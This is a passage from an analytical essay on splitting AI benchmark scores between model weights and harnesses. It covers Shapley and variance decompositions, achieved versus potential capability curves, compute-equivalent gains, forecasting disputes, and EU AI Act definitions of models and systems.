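Weights trained inside a harness may also come to depend on it, as OpenAI's models seem to depend on retained reasoning. A developer using OpenAI's servers can turn that feature on with a short setting, but anyone running the same weights elsewhere would first have to write the software for it. The length of the program that brings out the skill therefore depends on whether we count that software.

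The weights view is still defensible if it is restated as a claim about particular weights. Given fixed weights w, a stated language, a set of free tools and a computing budget, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score is a fact about w. Distilling the guide produces new weights, but anyone starting from the old ones still has to supply the guide, either as a prompt or through training. The claim is also substantive, because the same guide would do nothing for a network of random numbers. But on this view having a skill is a matter of degree, and it doesn't especially matter whether the last 20,000 bits are stored in a prompt or in the weights.

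## Splitting a benchmark score between model and harness

When a developer releases a new model and a new harness together, readers want to know how much each contributed to the higher score. Statisticians have two tools for this. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides a single gain among the parts that changed. Variance decomposition uses the scores of many models in many harnesses to estimate how much of the spread is associated with the model and how much with the harness.

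### Dividing a single gain

In the invented scores below, the new model and the new harness both help, and they help more together than separately.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 50% | 80% |

Upgrading both parts adds 60 points. As in the earlier example of a loop that runs tests, each part's credit depends on the order of the upgrades. The model adds 30 points if it is upgraded first and 50 if second, while the harness adds 10 if first and 30 if second.

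The Shapley value is each part's contribution averaged over all possible orders of adding the parts. Here it gives the model (30 + 50)/2 = 40 points and the harness (30 + 10)/2 = 20. According to *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), which uses it to explain errors in financial forecasts, it is the only formula with four properties: the shares add up to the whole gain, parts that always contribute equally get equal shares, a part that never adds anything gets nothing, and when two tests are combined, each part's share is the sum of its shares on the two tests.

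If the two upgrades worked independently, together they would add 30 + 10 = 40 points. They add 60, and the extra 20 points are the interaction. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) explains that the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the parts involved. The model therefore gets 30 + 10 = 40 points, and the harness gets 10 + 10 = 20. The equal split is a convention, and no measurement shows that half of the interaction came from the model.

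A Shapley value can also obscure whether a part helps alone or only in combination with other parts. *CO-GRAFT* studies search agents with four roles, including reasoning, and measures how scores change when a model improved by reinforcement learning takes over some of those roles. With a small Qwen model, using the improved model only for reasoning added 18.8 points, close to reasoning's Shapley value of 20.6. With a small Llama model, the same change added only 0.1 points, but reasoning's Shapley value was still 10.3 because improving it helped more when other roles were improved too.

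The split also depends on the starting point. Suppose the comparison in the table starts from random weights that score 0% in either harness, instead of from the old model. The total gain is then 80 points, of which 65 go to the new model and 15 to the new harness. The harness's share falls from a third to less than a fifth, even though the new model and both harnesses are the same.

### Ability as model plus harness plus pair

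With dozens of models and harnesses, researchers usually report shares of variance. In the same table, the average score is 45%. The new model averages 20 points above that and the old model 20 below, while the harnesses average 10 above and 10 below. Adding these effects to the average still misses each score by 5 points, which is the interaction. Variance is calculated from squared differences, so the model, harness and interaction contribute 400, 100 and 25, or 76%, 19% and 5% of the total. The interaction's share is therefore much smaller than its share of the 60-point gain, which was a third.

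Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applies this idea to public leaderboards with a method from educational testing. Each submitted system is like a student, and each task is like an exam question with its own difficulty. If p is the probability that a system solves a task, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = model + harness + pair − difficulty.

The pair term is the part of the score that the general effects of the model and the harness don't explain. It is positive when a model does better in a particular harness than their other results would predict.

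Bulut first fitted this formula to 166 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. Models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, harnesses for 38% and specific model-harness pairs for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran only one model. If a company's model appears only in that company's own harness, and the harness runs no other model, there is no way to calculate how much each contributed to the score. The software still returns a split for such systems, but it comes mostly from the assumptions built into the statistics.

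To get a more reliable split, Bulut repeatedly removed systems whose model appeared in only one harness or whose harness ran only one model. This left 35 systems built from 10 models and 10 harnesses. In this group, models accounted for 81% of the variance, harnesses for 14% and pairs for 5%. The intervals are wide, at 54–93% for models, 2–39% for harnesses and 2–14% for pairs.

The results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, are more precise because more of its models were run in several harnesses. Models accounted for 88% (82–93%), harnesses for 8% (4–14%) and model-harness pairs for 4% (2–6%).

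A share of 14% can still matter a great deal in practice. Bulut's estimates for the 35 systems imply that a harness one standard deviation better than average raises a 50% chance of solving a task to about 72%, while a model one standard deviation better raises the same chance to about 91%.

The pair term is small but not zero, and Bulut's tests clearly reject a formula without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent, compared with 38–39% in two other harnesses. Not all of the pair term is a true interaction, because it also includes chance variation between runs and differences that the leaderboard's labels don't record, such as a newer version of the harness or more attempts. Including two submissions whose broken files marked all or nearly all tasks as failed would have made the pair variance more than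 five times as large.

Bulut also tested how well the formula predicts the score of a system it has not seen, when the model and the harness have each appeared in other systems. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula's predictions were off by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 points when using the average of the model's other scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the formula was off by 4.1 points and the model's average by 4.9. Knowing the harness therefore improved the predictions slightly on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but not on SWE-bench Verified.

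### Running every model in every harness

Bulut's data come from teams that chose their own combinations, so the shares don't show what would happen if someone switched harnesses. Controlled experiments can show this because researchers run each model in each harness on the same tasks.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, models accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, harnesses for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Harnesses accounted for 25% when the models had to find facts in long patient records, or 40% with the interaction included. On multi-step work with clinical data, where success was rare, differences between repeated runs of the same system accounted for 40%, slightly more than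 the models did.

They also found that on calculation and record-retrieval tasks, harnesses differed mostly in whether the system delivered a usable answer. Answer rates for the same model differed by up to 54 percentage points across harnesses, but on questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

A second experiment removed one feature at a time from a purpose-built harness. Without the tool for writing and displaying a plan, GPT-OSS-120B lost 18 points on browser tasks because it gave up much sooner, after a median of 63 steps instead of 176.5. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score didn't change, so this is a pair effect, which depends on the combination of model and harness.

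On software tasks, differences between harnesses are often smaller. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks from a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

Dan and colleagues report that the model explains 2.7% of the variance and the harness 0.3%. These figures look very different from Bulut's, mainly because Dan and colleagues divided up the variance of single task results, most of which comes from task difficulty and chance. Bulut divided up only the differences in ability between systems. Without the parts due to tasks and chance, Dan and colleagues' figures become roughly 80% for models, 9% for harnesses and 11% for model-harness pairs.

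| Comparison | Model | Harness | Pair | Tasks and reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, all systems | 53% | 38% | 9% | – |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, 35 systems | 81% | 14% | 5% | – |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% | – |
| Wang, Zhao and Ding, medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Dan and colleagues, single task results | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 96.7% |

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. They tested each model in a shared harness called Terminus-2 and in its developer's own harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 to the much weaker GPT-5-nano, and a narrower range would have given a lower ratio.

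### Native harnesses and reruns

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found no average advantage from running a model in its developer's own harness, though many engineers assume there is one. It compared each model's native harness with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 private programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in its native harness, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in its own. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty, which ranges from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so the experiment didn't show that the harnesses are equally good.

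The average for Opus may also combine two opposite effects. With its native harness, Opus scored 9.0 points lower on 61 tasks from real software projects and 23.7 points higher on 19 problems from programming contests. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so another experiment would have to confirm the pattern.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve other harnesses, also found no consistent advantage for native harnesses. They won 10 of 20 comparisons with OpenCode and 6 of 20 with mini-SWE-agent, and the winner depended mostly on the task.

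Small differences like these are hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between runs of the same model in the same harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore included repeat runs when they tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. On the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of results from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best across the seven models.

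Particular pairs of model and harness did show large effects. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of each reply. When Claude Code's limit cut off a reply, the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its runs ended when a reply was cut off. All but one of those runs failed. Yet on the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent over two runs. Testing only one of these models would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode affects the other.

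### Why some studies find enormous gaps

Other comparisons show much larger differences. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified in one harness and 34% in another. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two harnesses. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce gaps of 34 points, even with only 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that for leading models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks.

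Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of harnesses. The higher scores came from SWE-Agent, which is designed to repair software, and the lower ones from HAL Generalist, a general-purpose harness. Liu and Han compared three harnesses, all designed for programming. A harness can also score badly because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

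The choice of models matters just as much. Bulut's SWE-bench data run from October 2023 to September 2026, and almost three years of progress between models makes the models' share large. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength, where the models' share is smaller. In the medical experiment, with all five models included, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness on all four kinds of task. With only the three main models, the harness mattered more on retrieval from long records.

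Studies find larger harness effects on token use than on success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. In Dan and colleagues' comparison, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, with little difference in success.

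A harness that uses more time or tokens can score lower when either is limited. In Arjmandi's experiment, Opus 4.8 reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs with the neutral harness and in only one with its native harness. Eleven of those 32 runs had already produced a correct repair, and Arjmandi counted them as successes. Counting them as failures would have lowered the neutral harness's score from 50% to about 43%, giving the native harness a lead of nearly six points. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found a similar pattern with limits on context. A harness that shortened old results scored much higher when the context window was tight, but scores on two standard benchmarks were close when there was plenty of room.

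Some of the remaining disagreement comes from using two different measures, both of which can be correct for the same leaderboard. A gap of 34 points describes one model in two harnesses, and people tend to quote the most striking gaps. A variance share averages over every model and harness in the set, including the many combinations where the harness makes little difference.

### Variance shares and heritability

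A variance share describes only the set of systems that researchers tested. Heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences, has the same limitation. Nearly all the variation in height will be genetic if a farmer plants varied seeds in uniform soil, but none of it will be if the seeds are genetically identical and the soil varies. Plants in both fields need genes and soil to grow, and neither percentage measures how much of a particular plant's height came from its genes.

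The two-by-two table works the same way. When the comparison includes the old model, the harness accounts for 19% of the variance. If a rival that scores 48% in the old harness and 78% in the new one replaces the old model, the harness accounts for more than 99% of the variance, because the two models are almost equally good. In both comparisons, the new harness raises the new model's score from 50% to 80%.

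A part can even perform an entire task and account for none of the variance in scores. Suppose researchers test ten models on multiplication, and every harness includes the same calculator. If some models write faulty requests and others don't, the models will account for nearly all the variance, even though the calculator does all the arithmetic. A test with only one harness also gives that harness a share of zero, however much it contributes. Defenders of the weights view therefore can't cite Bulut's 81% as evidence that 81% of the ability is in the weights.

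The two views also disagree about what to do with the pair term. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good match between model and harness is useful information for someone choosing a complete system, but a source of error for someone ranking models. The paper estimates the reliability of rankings of both systems and models, on a scale where 1 means that observed scores perfectly reflect lasting differences. Across the benchmarks studied, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models.

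Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because most benchmarks used only two or three harnesses. Leaderboards therefore measure the capability of whole systems well, but that of the weights alone much less well. To rank weights reliably, evaluators would need to run each model in more harnesses.

### Whether stronger models depend less on their harness

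Some results suggest that harnesses matter less as models improve. Inkling was the weakest of the three models that Dan and colleagues tested in several harnesses, and its scores varied the most. In Liu and Han's comparison, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. They also ran the earlier Claude Opus 5 in three variants of Claude Code: one without the file-editing tools, one without the shell and one released a year earlier. None of these changes moved its result by more than one task.

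However, a model that already solves nearly every task has little room to improve. Kimi K3 failed 4.0% of tasks in its worst harness and 2.3% in its best, while Inkling failed 15.9% and 8.4%. Inkling's difference is more than four times as large in percentage points, but the better harness removed a little under half of the failures for both models. GLM-5.3's failures fell by only about a quarter, so the share of failures removed shows no clear trend across the three models.

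Harder tasks can reverse the pattern. Shi and colleagues selected 82 tasks that leading models usually failed and ran nine models on them in two harnesses. The three strongest models gained the most from their native harnesses.

| Model | Native harness | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.4% | 11.0% |

The other six models scored below 10% in both harnesses, and none gained more than about one point over Terminus-2. This comparison isn't quite fair to them, because they ran in Claude Code rather than in a harness designed for them. The numbers are also small, since GPT-5.5's gain amounts to seven tasks in a single run. Still, the results are evidence that dependence on the harness doesn't simply fall as models get stronger. A better harness can help only with tasks that a model solves some of the time, and for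 a stronger model those tasks are harder.

The effect of a weaker harness also depends on what it lacks. Removing Opus 5's file-editing tools had little effect because it could still edit files through the shell. Terminus-2 has no built-in tools for images or the web, which a model may not be able to replace. GPT-6 Astra's large gap on ARC-AGI-3 likewise came from a harness that discarded its reasoning. A strong model may therefore score about the same in different well-equipped programming harnesses, but it could still do badly in one that doesn't provide something the task requires.

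## When a gain on fixed weights counts as new capability

If a new harness raises the score of year-old weights, a chart of AI progress can show the gain on the day the harness was discovered or a year earlier, when the weights were released. Splitting the score between model and harness doesn't settle which date to use. Either can be right, depending on whether the chart tracks what people could do with AI at the time or what the weights available then could do with a harness found later.

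### The achieved curve and the potential curve

For a given task and computing budget, the achieved curve, A(t), is the highest score that any existing system reaches at date t. A system exists once someone has combined its weights and harness. The potential curve, P(t), is the highest score that any weights existing at date t could reach with any harness in a fixed class H. In the earlier notation, P(t) is the largest C(w) among all weights whose training has ended by date t. H includes harnesses that meet its rules but that nobody has written yet.

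Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, and it scores 30% in the best harness anyone knows. In June, someone finds another harness in H that raises the same model's score to 70%. In December, a new model scores 75% in the June harness. The achieved curve is at 30% from January, 70% from June and 75% from December. The potential curve doesn't move in June, because no new weights appeared. It has been at 70% or more since January, and the June discovery only shows that the earlier estimate of 30% was too low.

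A gain on fixed weights can therefore be new capability on the achieved curve, but never on the potential curve. There, it corrects the estimate for every date since training ended. If the harness is outside H, perhaps because it contains the answers, the gain raises only the achieved curve and can push it above the potential curve.

The correction can also change how earlier progress looks. Suppose the previous year's model had scored 25%. If the June harness raises that model to 65%, the potential curve rose gently, from 65% to 70% to 75%. If the harness does nothing for the older model, the potential curve jumped by 45 points in January, even though measured scores rose by only five. Finding out which happened requires retesting the old weights. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that researchers seldom do this and put far more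 work into improving results from the newest models than into studying GPT-3 or Llama 2. The older part of the potential curve is therefore probably too low, which makes recent progress look steeper than it was.

H must also exclude help from later models. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini did far better with a harness written by GPT-5.5 than with those it wrote itself. If H allowed such help, each new model could raise the estimates for weights trained years before, and we would credit the old weights with the new model's work.

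### Two discoveries and their dates

The best-known discovery of this kind is a five-word prompt, "Let's think step by step", which leads the model to write out intermediate results. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested it with OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The model scored 17.7% when asked for the answer directly and 78.7% with the added prompt. On the harder GSM8K, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

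The model's training data ran to June 2021, and Kojima and colleagues tested it in April and May 2022, so its training ended between those dates. If H allows short prompts, the potential curve on MultiArith has been at least 78.7% since training ended.

It is less clear whether the achieved curve moved at all. Kojima and colleagues also gave the same weights eight worked examples with written reasoning, a technique another team had published earlier in 2022, and the score was 93.0%. If anyone had already tried that technique on these weights, the five-word prompt did not set a new overall record. Among prompts without worked examples, it raised the achieved curve by 61 points in the spring of 2022.

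The estimate for these weights rose again later that year. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that searches for better prompts. The program found a longer sentence, asking the model to work step by step to be sure of the answer, that raised the MultiArith score to 82.0%. Under an H without worked examples, the potential curve still starts on the day training ended, but it must now start at 82.0%.

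GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% because of two memory settings that OpenAI was already using in ChatGPT and Codex when it published the result. Sol running in Codex had also beaten a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. Customers had the more capable system, except for the code that connects the model to the games, before anyone had measured it on ARC-AGI-3. So even if capability belongs to the whole system, this capability existed before the announcement.

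| | Step-by-step prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends, and the potential curve rises | Between June 2021 and May 2022 | Before July 2026 |
| Someone combines weights and harness, and the achieved curve can rise | By May 2022 | When OpenAI first ran Sol with both settings |
| The score becomes public | May 2022 | 29 July 2026 |

A later discovery can't move the dates in the first row. It can only raise the score that belongs to them.

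### Converting a gain into training compute

A gain of 61 points on word problems is hard to compare with a gain of 25 points on a set of games. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the improved harness, and a model of the same family would need an estimated training computation C′ to reach that score without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is then C′/C.

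Their estimate for written reasoning uses PaLM, a family of Google models. On GSM8K, adding written reasoning to the 62-billion-parameter version raised its score more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the smaller model took 2.9 × 10²³ operations and the larger took 2.5 × 10²⁴, a ratio of 8.7, which Davidson and colleagues round to 9. Google would have needed roughly nine times as much computation to get the same rise from training alone.

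The unit can also be converted into time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a ninefold increase takes about a year and a half, so on this test the prompt brought the achieved curve forward by that long.

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Many involved light training, so they were not gains on fixed weights. Extra sampling with AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming model, required no such training. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts, a gain equivalent to increasing training computation more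 than 100-fold. But that figure excludes the computation the smaller model used to make a thousand times as many attempts.

Davidson and colleagues repeat the estimate for written reasoning in an appendix, using newer models on eight benchmarks, and on seven of them get only 1.2 to 2, compared with the earlier figure of 9. Those gains are equivalent to between seven weeks and six months of growth in computing budgets. The newer tests were mostly less mathematical, so written reasoning helped less. PaLM's largest version had also been trained on too little text for its size, so it gained less from scaling than it should have, which made the prompt look better by comparison. On the eighth benchmark, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the conversion gave a meaningless 0.05.

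A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the harness is very good or that more training hardly helps on that test. In an extreme case, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of 1,200,000 on one benchmark for Minerva, a mathematics model, with extra training and majority voting, though they find some of their estimates implausible. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* adds that very large values describe training runs nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text to train on.

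Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used the same unit to measure models trained to reason at length before answering. It estimated their advantage over earlier models at about 10 on science and mathematics tests, with the training and the longer thinking contributing roughly equally. The two contributions multiply, so each is worth about 3. Only the longer thinking resembles a fixed-weights gain, because reasoning training changes the weights. The split is uncertain because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

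Several improvements together usually produce a smaller gain than their separate gains suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of changes to network design and training, the total gain was 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7x. Davidson and colleagues expect the same for harness improvements but had too little data to check. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to work out how fast such gains grow over the years and concluded that this would require new experiments.

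For many agents, C′ doesn't exist, because a model without tools can't browse the web or run code however long its developer trains it. Evaluators could compare two harnesses that both have the tools, but training computation has become a less reliable guide to capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the first, general phase of training used 90–99% of all training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act. Since then, developers have come to rely much more on later training and on data that other models generate.

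### One event, two forecasts

AI forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and they disagree about whether it will be sudden or gradual. Both sides look for jumps or smooth trends in past progress. They can often cite the same event as evidence, because progress can be plotted for the weights alone or for the whole system.

In late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 held the record on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games with 30.2%. About six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra raised it to 99.9%. Forecasters who expect jumps can cite this 70-point rise in the achieved curve. Those who expect smooth progress can reply that the two models ran in different harnesses, and use the potential curve instead. Opus 5 reached 99.95%, apparently on the public games, when the Strands Agents harness let it write programs. If H allows such harnesses, the July weights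 could already play these games almost perfectly, and the potential curve barely rose in September.

But the first forecaster can switch curves too. The older GPT-5.5 had scored 41.2% on the public games in a similar harness, so the potential curve also has a large rise somewhere between GPT-5.5 and Opus 5. The second forecaster can answer that the public games may have been in Opus 5's training data. The exchange can go on indefinitely because neither forecaster said in advance what evidence would count against their view.

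To make a testable forecast, each forecaster has to specify the test items, the scoring rule, the curve, the allowed harnesses and the computing budget. They also have to say whether a model counts from the end of its training or from its release, since outsiders often know only the release date. They have to define a jump, such as a rise of more than 20 points within three months. Anyone who forecasts the potential curve must also agree to retest older weights in each new harness and set a date after which further discoveries no longer count, or the estimate could keep changing indefinitely.

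Suppose someone had predicted in July that scores on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's Standard harness would jump in this sense, counting each model from its release date. They would have been right, because Astra scored 62.7%, a rise of 32.5 points. Astra's 54.8% at high reasoning effort, the only setting at which Opus 5 has a score, is also a jump. The same prediction about the potential curve, which allows retained reasoning, can't be checked until someone runs Opus 5 on those games with its reasoning retained.

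Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, come close to meeting these conditions. In February 2025 they forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. They predicted 54% for agents in one simple harness, with three tools and a cap of 50 messages. Because the harness is fixed, this forecast tracks the weights, although one simple harness gives only a lower bound on what they could do. They predicted 87% for the best agents on public leaderboards, whatever their harness, which is a forecast of the achieved curve. The gap between harnesses was already large when they wrote, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring about 33% in theirs and 62.2% in the best public one.

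Pimpale and colleagues assume that progress is smooth. They extend a straight line through the ratings that human users give leading models, then convert the ratings into benchmark scores. A sudden jump would therefore count against their method. But their forecast doesn't limit how much computation the leaderboard agents can use, and they warn that it leaves out recent gains from longer computation at answer time. If the leaderboard score were far above 87%, a defender of the method could still attribute the difference to the amount of computation used.

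The choice of baseline can also determine whether a measurement shows progress. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, transformers needed about 8 times less training computation than LSTMs, an older network design, to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the computing budget. If budgets rise each year but nobody has invented anything since the first transformer, comparing each year's transformer with an LSTM will still show steady progress in algorithms, while comparing it with the first transformer will show none.

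Better algorithms can also arrive long before their effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers what would happen if AI took over AI research and quickly found much better training algorithms. In its most extreme example, the available training computation limits how far better algorithms can raise capability. Capability would then rise gradually after a sudden burst of discoveries, as developers built the computers to exploit them. The same may sometimes be true of harness discoveries, since larger models often gain more from them. A method that does little for today's weights could add a lot to next year's, and the potential curve would then rise with the new weights even though the method was old.

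### Abilities that nobody has found yet

Someone interested in jobs or scientific output may reply that only the achieved curve matters, because an ability that nobody knows how to use affects neither. People can also observe the achieved curve, while estimates of the potential curve are always open to revision. On this view, arguing about what text-davinci-002 could have done in early 2022 is like arguing about how much oil lay under a field before anyone drilled.

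*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* makes the opposite case for dangerous abilities, arguing that companies move on to the next model before they have understood the last one, so today's models have abilities nobody has found. Many safety plans depend on red lines, levels of measured ability at which developers must stop or add protections. If measured ability lags behind potential ability, a model may be far past a red line by the time a test shows it has reached it. The problem is worse with open weights, because a developer can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

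The comparison with oil supports the second side. An undiscovered oil field is harmless until someone drills, but once weights are released, anyone can start searching them for a dangerous ability at any time, and the developer can't know who will succeed first. The hazard is more serious when the harness that brings out the ability is easier to find. An ability that five ordinary words can bring out is nearly public already, while one that takes a skilled team months of work is a danger mainly from groups that have such teams. The potential curve treats both cases alike, so it is a good upper limit on what released weights might do in allowed harnesses, but it doesn't give the probability that someone will get them to do it this year.

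Replies to the post dispute how large the hidden reserve of capability is. One argues that it has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to draw out whatever they can test. It concedes that enormous spending on computation at answer time might give results 6 to 12 months early, but at an impractical cost. Another reply says that current models fail at difficult bugs because their thinking is shallow, and that no harness will fix this. The post's author answers that people in 2022 couldn't have listed today's techniques either, so failing to think of new ones now is weak evidence that none exist.

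One reply proposes a good test, which is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if given the best possible elicitation. If they could, the potential curve has been nearly flat and most recent progress came from harnesses. If they fell far short in every harness anyone tried, most of the progress came from new weights. The answer may differ by task. Another reply reports that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on SWE-bench with little more than a command line and 74% with a fuller set-up, so the reserve there was probably small. Developers have worked much less on running a shop or using a web browser, and several respondents expect larger reserves there.

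### Whether the gap is closing

If elicitation gaps shrank to nothing, the achieved and potential curves would meet, and it would no longer matter which one a forecaster chose. The 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracks a similar gap on SWE-bench, between the best model in a minimal harness and the best model in the best harness that outsiders had built. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and then began to narrow. Until then, even the newest models in the minimal harness had not caught up with the previous generation's best agent. AISI can't tell whether the gap narrowed because harnesses had begun to matter less, because scores were nearing the top of the benchmark, or because harness builders hadn't caught up with the latest models.

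A controlled experiment in June 2026 found no general tendency for the harness's effect to shrink as models become more capable. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. One harness was a simple loop, another separated planning from execution, and the third added a role that reviews progress. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. Within Anthropic's Claude family, this prediction held only on the easier tasks. The table gives the difference between each model's scores in its best and worst harnesses, in percentage points, with models ordered by capability.

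| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks (Level 1) | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Harder tasks (Level 2) | 26 | 22 | 28 |

On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the reviewer. These results support Starace's conclusion that the gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve", though the size of the gap is less certain. The figures leave out runs affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces Opus's gap on the harder tasks from 28 points to 14. The simple loop also had different tools, which may be why it did badly. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may do some of the planning that the other two harnesses supply.

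Results from machine-learning engineering suggest the opposite. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave agents 24 hours to solve data-science competition problems. Their minimal harness ran one long session in which the model could read and write files and run code. With leading open-weight models, none of the four elaborate public harnesses they tested beat it. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of them scored higher on average, but the difference was within the uncertainty.

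Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that developers now train models to do what those elaborate harnesses were built to do, such as deciding which solution to improve next. If so, the potential curve has risen even for an H that contains only simple harnesses, and the elaborate ones now add little. The minimal harness was still essential, because letting the model run code and see the results, instead of sending back a finished script, had by far the largest effect of anything they tested.

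The published record may give a poor picture of either trend. *Frontier Lag* (2026) distinguishes a model's elicitation gap from a second gap in the academic literature, which arises when papers test older models or weaker set-ups and then describe what AI can do. Starace cites an audit of 4,766 papers in which the median paper tested a model 10.85 points behind the leading models of its time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. A forecaster who estimates the achieved curve from published papers will therefore date many abilities too late, and may see a jump when the literature catches up.

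## Which unit laws, release decisions and safety tests use

Anyone who writes a law or safety policy for AI has to decide whether it covers weights, systems or a mixture of the two. That choice determines whether a better harness for old weights creates a new duty.

### Models and systems in European law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs that can affect its surroundings. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and become part of many different systems. None of its 68 entries defines "AI model" itself. According to one of the Act's explanatory notes, reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a model needs further components,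 such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still defines general-purpose models, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

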